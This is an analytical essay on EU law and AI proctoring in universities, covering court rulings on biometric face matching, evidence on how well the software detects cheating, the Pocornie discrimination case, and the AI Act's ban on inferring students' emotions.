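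In a 2024 ruling on proctored university exams, summarised in Corte di Cassazione's *Riservatezza* (2024), Italy's highest civil court held that software processes biometric data if it analyses a student's features or behaviour and produces a video or photo that allows or confirms identification. This applies whether or not a person then reviews the result. The court's position on human review is close to the Commission's view under the AI Act.

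The Erfurt case is the most recent of the three and the most informative about face recognition. Jennifer Kretzschmar, a trainee teacher, took 12 remote exams, some of them practice runs, in 2020 and 2021. The program, WISEflow, photographed her at irregular intervals and used an Amazon service to compare each picture with a reference photo. If the match fell below 99%, the program alerted the invigilator, who was supposed to hear the student's side and then decide whether to start a cheating procedure. Her score never fell below 99%. She sued for at least €1,000, and the regional court dismissed the claim in October 2024.

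In November 2025, the higher regional court of Thuringia awarded a student €200 because she had never explicitly consented to the processing of her biometric data (Thüringer OLG, 2025). The court found that neither choosing to take the exam at home nor tolerating the reference photo counted as consent. Pictures of her face on Instagram did not help the university's case either, because publishing a photo is not the same as publishing the biometric data extracted from it.

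heise online's *OLG Ruling* names students' lack of a real choice as an important reason for the decision. The judgment argues almost the opposite. Because students could have taken exams in other ways, the court saw no public interest that required face recognition without explicit consent.

Kretzschmar had feared that moving her head would trigger an alert, and the court accepted this fear as minor damage. In ordinary video supervision, a person must first notice something suspicious, but in Erfurt the software raised the suspicion, which left students feeling powerless against it. The court still found no breach of the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, because an alert led only to a human check. Under Annex III of the AI Act, however, a system can be high-risk even if it makes no decisions. A tool that only compares faces, as WISEflow's recognition function did, might still qualify for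 the Commission's exemption for identity checks.

Erfurt still uses WISEflow and now requires written consent for monitored exams at home. Such consent is more convincing if the student can take the same exam on campus. The Italian university eCampus, which used face recognition to check attendance at online courses, defended the practice by telling the regulator that students were free to refuse because other institutions offered the courses in person (Garante Privacy, 2026). The regulator still found no adequate legal basis and fined the university €50,000.

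### Does it catch cheating?

In the best-known controlled study, *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues (2021) at the University of Twente in the Netherlands had 30 computer science students take a monitored test. They asked six to cheat and five others to act nervously but work honestly. Proctorio flagged none of the six cheats, while a person who independently checked the recordings caught one.

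That is a bad result, but six is a small sample. Even software that caught a third of such cheats on average would miss all six about 9% of the time. Computer science students are also better than most at getting around software. The experiment could not measure deterrence, because the researchers had told the six to cheat. They likened proctoring to a placebo, which may have some effect because people believe in it. The test is five years old, and the software and the methods of cheating have changed since, so it is weak evidence of the accuracy of products on sale in 2026.

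Even a much better detector would produce many false alarms. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 students cheat, and that the software flags 80% of the cheats and 10% of the honest students. It would then flag 40 cheats and 95 honest students, so about 70% of the flagged students would be innocent. A careful reviewer can tell them apart, but a hurried one who trusts the flags will accuse innocent students. When providers state their systems' accuracy, as the Act will require, universities should ask for the false-alarm rate as well as the detection rate, because the detection rate doesn't show how many honest students are flagged.

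### Is supervision needed?

Older studies suggest that a lack of supervision raises scores slightly. Steger, Schroeders and Gnambs combined 49 studies of ability tests, with about 100,000 participants in total, and found that people scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher without supervision. The gap was larger when answers were easy to look up. Chan and Ahn (2023) compared supervised classroom exams with unsupervised online exams in 18 courses at Iowa State University in spring 2020. Students who did well in one tended to do well in the other, with an average correlation of 0.59. They concluded that unsupervised exams could still measure learning.

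Both sets of results date from before chatbots were widely used. In a study published in 2024, Scarfe and colleagues submitted AI-written answers to unsupervised online exams at the University of Reading, in England, under the names of 33 invented students. The markers, who did not know about the study, failed to flag 94% of the AI-written answers.

Models have since become far more capable. In August 2026 a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded that AI could give credible answers to "almost any written assignment in our undergraduate curriculum", Higher Ed Dive reports. The assignments included essays, mathematical proofs and programming tasks, according to Constantin (2026) in *MIT report says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets*. Constantin expects universities to respond with more supervision, and notes that Princeton has dropped its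 honour code, which was more than a century old.

Evidence from before chatbots that unsupervised exams work well enough is therefore no longer a good guide for written exams. But universities can supervise exams without proctoring software that judges behaviour. They can use human invigilators in a hall, oral exams, or locked-down computers on campus, as Bocconi University does for some written exams. Proctoring software is easier to justify for students who cannot come to campus, but these students are also the least able to refuse it.

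### Unequal flags and the Pocornie case

Yoder-Himes and colleagues (2022) examined the flags that an automated proctoring program gave to about 350 students at an American university. The program marked Black students and students with darker skin for review more often than others, and women with the darkest skin most often. The study covered only a few courses, and a flag is not a finding of cheating. Still, students whom the software flags more often face more inquiries, even if every reviewer is fair. Face detection has improved since 2022, so the size of the gap may be different today.

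Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student in bioinformatics at VU Amsterdam, brought the first prominent European case on this question. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022), Proctorio sometimes failed to detect her face during the pandemic and removed her from exams with messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark". The university blamed an unstable internet connection. Proctorio said that an external investigation had found nothing wrong with its software.

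She complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose rulings are not binding. In December 2022 the Institute decided that she had presented enough facts to support a presumption of discrimination. This shifted the burden of proof to the university, which had ten weeks to show that the software had not discriminated, according to Privacy International's *Free University must prove anti-cheating software did not discriminate*. Some accounts stop here, which makes the case look like a victory over Proctorio.

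In its final ruling, in October 2023, the Institute found that the software had not discriminated against her after all. The university showed that her login problems had other causes, including a poor connection and her glasses, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all*. The Institute also accepted that, under the pressure of the pandemic, the university had relied on Proctorio's own information instead of testing the software in advance. But it found that the university had discriminated in how it handled her complaint, which had waited for seven months. VU Amsterdam apologised. The university's statement, *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), describes the finding on the software as specific to this case, so the finding does not establish that Proctorio works equally well for everyone.

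If the AI Act's duties had applied, they would probably have changed the evidence more than the outcome. The provider would have had to examine its data for bias before selling the product and, where appropriate, state how well the system performed for particular groups of users. VU Amsterdam could still have relied on the provider's information, but the provider would have faced penalties if it had skipped those tests. Testing might also have revealed a problem with glasses, which many students wear.

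Logs would have mattered most, because the dispute was about why particular logins failed. A high-risk system's automatic logs could have helped to show whether the connection dropped or the software failed to detect a face. But logs must be kept for a minimum of only six months, and the university left the complaint untouched for seven, so it could already have deleted them.

The university would have had to plan for complaints before the first exam, as part of its fundamental rights impact assessment, but the Act sets no deadline for answering them. Human oversight might have helped sooner, if a proctor had been available to check Pocornie's ID by eye and let her in. This analysis assumes that the face check is part of the proctoring product. If a company sold it separately and relied on the Commission's identity-check exemption, the high-risk duties would not apply to the step where Pocornie's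 problems began.

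## The ban on inferring emotions and where it meets exam monitoring

The EU AI Act bans proctoring software that also estimates how anxious a student is. Article 5(1)(f) forbids providers to sell, and deployers to use, AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The 2026 amendment did not postpone it, and the exemption for older high-risk systems does not apply to it. A university that uses a banned system breaks the law even if the vendor said it was legal. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*. This maximum is more than twice the one for breaches of the high-risk duties.

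Recital 44 gives two reasons for the ban. The first is that the science is weak, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person is not consistent. The second is the imbalance of power at work and in education. A student can hardly refuse a system that the university imposes, and its output could lead staff to treat that student, or a whole group, unfairly.

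### How the ban entered the Act

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 did not contain the ban. It would have required users of emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it, and it classed such tools as high-risk only in policing, migration and border control. Two months later, in a joint opinion quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the EU's data protection authorities called the use of AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and said it should be prohibited, except for purposes such as health and research.

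The Council did not take this up in its version of December 2022. The Parliament's amendments of June 2023 included a ban for policing, border management, workplaces and education. In the final negotiations in December 2023, the two institutions limited the ban to workplaces and education and added the medical and safety exceptions.

The classroom products in the public debate came mostly from outside the EU. Article 19, a free-expression organisation that campaigned for a ban, published a report in 2021 on China's market for emotion recognition, including its use in schools. The best-known trial took place in 2018 at a secondary school in Hangzhou, where cameras scanned pupils' faces every 30 seconds and sorted their expressions into categories such as happy, angry and neutral. In 2022 Intel and an American company, Classroom Technologies, were developing software to detect boredom and confusion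 in online lessons. Within the EU, a Paris business school announced in 2017 that it would use webcams to estimate students' attentiveness during online lectures. These cases showed that schools would try such products but provided little evidence on whether the software was accurate.

### What counts as inferring an emotion

The fullest interpretation of the ban is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*, dated 4 February 2025. Like the later draft guidelines on high-risk systems, they are not binding.

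Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data, but the European Commission limits the ban to inferences from such data, to keep it consistent with the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. The ban therefore covers software that concludes from a pupil's voice, face, posture or typing rhythm that the pupil is frustrated, but not software that concludes this from the wording of a chat message.

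Under the AI Act, biometric data does not have to identify anyone, whereas the GDPR's definition covers only data that allows or confirms a person's unique identification. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that, under recital 14, the Act's concept should be interpreted in light of the GDPR's. If the GDPR definition applied, many emotion recognition systems would fall outside the ban because they cannot tell one person from another. The Commission's wider reading is more convincing because lawmakers left the identification requirement out of the Act's definition, and a recital cannot add it.

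Recital 18 gives happiness, anger, shame and other examples of emotions. The list is open, and a vendor cannot avoid the ban by calling anger an "attitude". Pain and fatigue do not count because they are physical states, and a visible expression or gesture is not in itself an emotion. Software may detect that a student is frowning or smiling, but it may not infer that the student is unhappy or happy.

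Attention is harder to classify. The European Commission gives the use of emotion recognition to infer students' "interest and attention" as an example of a banned practice, although recital 18 doesn't list attention among the emotions and drowsiness is a physical state. It may be legal for a program to report how many minutes a student looked at the screen, but probably not to turn the same measurements into an attention score. The ban doesn't cover a dashboard that measures engagement by clicks and completed exercises, because it uses no biometric data.

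"Education institutions" has the same broad meaning here as in the Commission's reading of point 3. It also covers applicants, although they are not students yet. The guidelines' education examples work mostly as pairs:

| Setting | Outside the ban | Banned |
|---|---|---|
| Online exam | Tracking a student's gaze to detect unauthorised material | Also detecting emotional arousal or anxiety |
| Online lecture | Detecting that students are talking to each other by phone | Also detecting arousal, anxiety or interest |
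| Training | Emotion recognition in role-play for future actors or teachers, if the results cannot affect evaluation or certification | Emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention |
| Language learning | An emotion-reading app that someone uses outside an institution | The same app if an institution requires it |
| Admissions | No example | Emotion recognition during admission tests |
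| Student support | Assisting students with autism, or improving access for blind or deaf students | Assessing well-being, motivation or satisfaction with learning |

The role-play example has no clear basis in Article 5(1)(f), because the ban does not depend on whether the results affect anyone's marks. The example makes sense if the ban exists to protect students from the institution's power, but a teacher who sees the results every week may find it hard to ignore them when marking.

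The European Commission interprets the two exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic use covers only CE-marked medical devices, and a system for detecting burnout or depression among students does not qualify. Safety means protecting life and health, not protecting property against theft or fraud, so a university cannot justify emotion detection in an exam as a security measure against cheating. Even a permitted use must be strictly necessary and limited in time and scale, and there must be no less intrusive alternative. The institution may not reuse the data for other purposes.

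### A proctoring product with four functions

Suppose a company sells universities a program that matches each student's face with an ID photo, follows the student's gaze, logs keystrokes, and calculates a stress score from face and voice.

On its own, the face matching would escape the high-risk class through the Commission's exemption for identity checks.

Gaze tracking is not banned as long as the software uses it only to check whether a student is consulting forbidden material. It is high-risk under point 3(d).

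The Act's treatment of keystroke monitoring depends on how the keystrokes are analysed. A plain log that nobody analyses with AI is not regulated as an AI system. Software that looks for typing patterns typical of copying is high-risk under letter (d). Software that infers from the same typing that the student is nervous is banned.

The company might argue that its stress score measures a physical state, like fatigue. The European Commission does not discuss that argument directly, but it treats detecting anxiety in an exam as banned and does not accept general monitoring of stress levels at work as a health or safety measure. A stress score that helps a proctor decide whom to suspect is very close to detecting anxiety in an exam. Calling the score a well-being feature would not help. The ban might not cover a heart-rate reading that the software does not interpret, but that reading would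 be of little use to a proctor.

The whole product is illegal as long as it includes the stress score. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems state, in a passage on employment software, that when a system is both banned and listed as high-risk, the ban prevails, whatever safeguards it has. The same must hold in education, because a high-risk listing cannot authorise what Article 5 forbids. Human review, consent forms and accuracy tests would not make the product legal.

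If the company removes the stress score, it can keep the other functions, but under the Commission's rule on combined systems the whole product would be high-risk, including the face matching. The stress score is already illegal, but the duties for the gaze tracking apply only from December 2027. Until then, data protection law is the main constraint.

Turning the emotion score off in the settings may not be enough to comply with the ban. A university that never switches the score on does not use it, but the European Commission says in a footnote that, for selling a system, it matters whether the technology is capable of inferring emotions. Read literally, this would cover any general chatbot that can describe the mood of a face in a photo, so capability alone can hardly be enough to ban a system in every case. For an exam product, removing the function is safer than disabling it.

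### Emotion systems outside the ban

A system that falls outside the ban is usually still high-risk. Under paragraph 216 of the European Commission's draft, it can qualify as high-risk through one of the education uses in point 3 of Annex III or through point 1(c), which lists emotion recognition in any sector. A medical device that reads a student's emotions for therapy would normally qualify under point 1(c).

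A voluntary language app that only corrects pronunciation is outside the high-risk class, but one that also infers frustration from the learner's voice is high-risk under point 1(c) of Annex III. This applies even if only the learner sees the result, and the European Commission takes the same position on a smartwatch that shows wearers their own emotions. Under Article 50(3), deployers of emotion recognition must also inform the people exposed to it, a duty that has applied since August 2026.

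Neither the ban nor point 1(c) covers an AI tutor that estimates a pupil's mood from typed messages. Such a tutor is high-risk only if it does something else on the list, such as grading. This is a large gap, since text may be the more practical way to infer emotions in education. Schlegel and colleagues (2025) gave six language models standard tests of emotional intelligence, which describe situations in words. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people. The tests did not measure whether a model can tell what a particular pupil feels, but the results suggest that a camera isn't always needed.

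### Is an intention to cheat an emotion?

The definition of an emotion recognition system in Article 3(39) covers "emotions or intentions", but the ban in Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, concludes that the ban seems to leave intentions out. It wrongly adds that recital 44 does not mention intentions either. The recital warns about systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, although its sentence on what to prohibit refers only to a person's emotional state.

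On the other side, Kupiec, a Polish researcher and data protection lawyer, argues in *Teaching without emotions* that the ban should cover exam tools that use eye movements or facial cues to infer a student's intentions, such as a likely intent to glance off-screen. Kupiec claims that Article 5(1)(f) explicitly mentions intentions, which it does not. But the Dutch data protection authority also includes intentions, as the Future of Privacy Forum reports, and so does the European Commission in paragraph 245 of its guidelines.

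The Commission does not follow this through. It places gaze tracking in exams outside the ban because the software infers no emotions, and does not ask whether the software infers an intention. If every suspicion of cheating counted as an inferred intention, Article 5 would ban much of the exam monitoring that Annex III lists as high-risk, which the lawmakers cannot have intended.

The narrow reading therefore has the stronger legal case, especially since a rule with such high fines should not be applied beyond its wording. The broad reading can still work if it separates conduct from purpose. A report that a student looked down twelve times, or probably read from a phone, concerns conduct, while a prediction from facial cues that the student is about to cheat concerns purpose. Many products give a single suspicion score, which could reflect either. Until a court decides, a careful vendor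 would report what the camera recorded and leave a human to judge the motive.

The Future of Privacy Forum also considers it unclear whether the ban applies when emotion detection is only a secondary function, for instance in a program that mainly monitors a test. The European Commission has answered this for exams by stating that gaze tracking is banned if the institution also uses the system to detect emotions. The Commission puts security cameras that scan a football crowd for aggression outside the ban, even though they inevitably pick up the stewards, because employees are not their target. A vendor could not use this example to defend emotion detection in exams, where students are the target.

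### Would better accuracy change the argument?

In a 2019 paper that the European Commission cites, Barrett and colleagues reviewed the research on facial expressions and emotion. They asked how reliably people make a given expression when they feel the associated emotion, how specific the expression is to that emotion, and whether the link holds across cultures and situations. These questions match the concerns in recital 44 about reliability, specificity and generalisability. On average, adults in the studies scowled about 30% of the time when they were angry. People also scowl when they are concentrating, as students are expected to do in an exam.

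A 2021 meta-analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols found similar results for six basic emotions. People who felt one of them showed the full predicted expression about 13% of the time, or 23% if partial expressions counted. Stronger feelings went with stronger expressions, but the average correlation was only 0.30.

AI has become good at recognizing posed facial expressions. Nelson and colleagues (2025) showed three general-purpose models 672 photographs of actors. The best, GPT-4o, named the intended expression in roughly 85% of them, about as well as human observers, though it often mistook fear for surprise. Newer models may well do better, but the correct answer in such a test is the expression the actor was told to make. Better recognition of posed faces does not solve the problem that Barrett and colleagues described, because a program can correctly identify a scowl and still be wrong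 about whether the person is angry.

Combining the face with voice, heart rate and context might work better, and nobody can rule out a much more accurate system. Kupiec reports that some commentators see this as a loophole, because the ban could lose its justification once the technical flaws are fixed. Kupiec disagrees, because the ban rests mainly on the power institutions hold over students, which even a perfectly accurate system would not change. Nobody can check a claim that someone is bored or contemptuous against what that person feels, so even a permitted medical use would be hard to reconcile with the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate.

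Kupiec is right about the current law. Article 5(1)(f) contains no accuracy threshold, so a provider cannot avoid the ban by showing that its system is accurate. But power alone explains too little as a justification for the ban. Universities have the same power over students when they track their gaze, which the Act permits, or when software infers frustration from their messages, which the ban does not cover. Distrust of biometric emotion reading helps explain why lawmakers set the ban's limits where they did. If the science improved greatly, the case for the ban would be weaker but would remain, and only the Parliament and the Council could change the ban. The Commission reviews the list of bans every year but cannot amend it by delegated act, as it can Annex III.

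### Enforcement so far

There has been little enforcement. The Act's penalty rules took effect in August 2025, but enforcement of most of its provisions began only on 2 August 2026, according to European Parliament Research. Two months earlier, the Commission's annual review had found no reported breaches of Article 5, according to the Portuguese government notice *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (digitalGOV, 2026). In September, Denmark's digital agency announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, 2026) that it had finished its first inspections for banned practices, including in the telemarketing industry.

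The closest precedent is a data protection decision. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that in 2022 Hungary's authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded calls. The authority stressed the subordinate position of the bank's employees, and recital 44 raises a similar concern about workers and students. It treated the voice data as ordinary personal data, so a student could bring a similar complaint without proving that the data was biometric.

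The absence of reported breaches is weak evidence that schools and vendors comply. A student can see that the webcam is on, but not whether the software calculates a stress score. An authority would have to inspect the product or obtain its documentation to find out.
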